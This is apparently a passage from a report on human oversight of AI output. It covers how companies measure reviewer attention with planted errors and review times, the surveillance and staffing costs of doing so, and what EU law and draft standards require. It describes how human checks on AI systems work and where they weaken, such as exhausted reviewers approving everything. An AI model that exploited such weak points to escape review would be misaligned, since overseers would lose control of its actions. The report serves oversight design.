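Review time is just as easy to misread. The time between the opening of a pull request and its review includes hours in a queue, so a company needs to record how long the reviewer had the change open. Even that figure may include time the reviewer spent away from the screen. The clearest warning is a time too short for anyone to have read the item, such as 20 seconds for a 400-line change. The company can't tell from the time alone whether the reviewer was tired, habituated or in a hurry, but the change needs another look in any case.

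These measures take little effort, but nobody has shown that any of them predicts missed faults in AI review. Their best use is to choose which approvals to recheck.

### Objections

Checking reviewers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the data for performance appraisals, and say that more work is needed on how best to handle this. A company can reduce this risk by reporting results for the team, deleting individual records after a short time and using them only to adjust schedules and training.

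Short-term scores are also too noisy to use in appraisals. Suppose 20 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80%, and each is tested on 20 planted errors. By chance alone, the lowest scorer will usually catch 65% or less and the highest 95% or more.

In the EU, software that scores reviewers could fall under strict rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, lists AI that monitors workers' performance as high-risk, including when the workers are freelancers. It mentions an exception for some systems that serve only safety purposes. A simple count of planted errors probably isn't an AI system.

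Reviewers may also start working to improve the measure instead of their reviews. A reviewer whose manager checks review times can leave each item open for longer, and one whose manager looks for long runs of approvals can reject a harmless command now and then. It is harder to cheat on a test with planted errors, because catching them requires looking for faults. A reviewer could still catch every one by flagging everything, so the company has to count false alarms as well. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets for the volume of output, which give people a reason not to look closely. Keeping the results out of pay decisions would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

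These measures require very different amounts of staff time. For a team of 20 reviewers, planting five errors per 100 items would take about one extra reviewer, plus the time needed to write the errors. Auditing 10% of items would take two extra reviewers, and a full second reading would take 20. Giving reviewers ten minutes away from review after every 20 minutes of it would take ten extra reviewers, unless they can do other useful work in that time, as airport staff can. Sending fewer items for review could free up some of the time needed. EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly isn't ready for use.

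Companies might also meet these limits by giving the extra work to less skilled reviewers, which could lower accuracy. If an expert catches 80% of faults when fresh and 70% after three hours, a fresh replacement who catches 60% would make things worse. Replacing the expert improves accuracy only if the replacement catches more faults than the tired expert. A company can measure both rates with planted errors, once it has enough of them. Equally skilled reviewers in another time zone could improve accuracy, since they could do the night's work during their own day.

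### What the law asks for

The main EU rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

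That last requirement is for awareness, but people can know about a tendency in general without noticing when it affects them. Article 14 has a stronger safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

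According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies and public bodies that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. "Support" could include enough time and rest, but the article doesn't define it and leaves organisations free to manage their own resources.

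None of these duties applies yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. But they let the Commission limit Article 14 for some of those products where other laws protect people equally well, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so the Act may never regulate how people approve the agents' commands.

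Data protection law already restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites European guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result. A reviewer who approves everything out of exhaustion might therefore not count as a human reviewer in law, although the guidelines don't mention tiredness.

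### Whether any rule limits hours or load

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act limits how long a person may oversee an AI system or how many items they may judge. The EU's general working-time rules, which cover many employed reviewers, limit the working week to 48 hours and entitle people to a rest break if they work more than six hours in a day. But these rules would still allow someone to approve prompts for hours without a break.

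Official guidance covers testing more fully than working hours. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests building a "forced error mode" into high-risk systems as a way to meet the requirement on awareness. The mode plants errors to test whether users trust the system too much. EDPS also recommends planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, provided the tests don't harm anyone or disrupt the work. Both documents are voluntary.

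Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. A draft European standard on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN, titles its edition *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list includes "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias", but has no heading for hours, shifts or breaks. ISO/IEC's international guidance, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also a draft.

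The closest thing to a limit on load is the EDPS recommendation of a maximum for each shift, but it leaves the number to each institution. An institution could follow it by setting a maximum of 2,000 items. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance that range from simple checklists to expensive tests of whether oversight works. A regulator that chose to test whether oversight works could ask for the pooled catch rate on planted errors late in a shift. An institution that set a very high maximum would find this much harder to satisfy.

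Employers don't yet have AI-specific guidance on reviewers' hours, but they could plan schedules using ISO's (2024) general standard on mental workload. It applies to all kinds of mental work and covers time of day, shift work, time off between shifts, and breaks.
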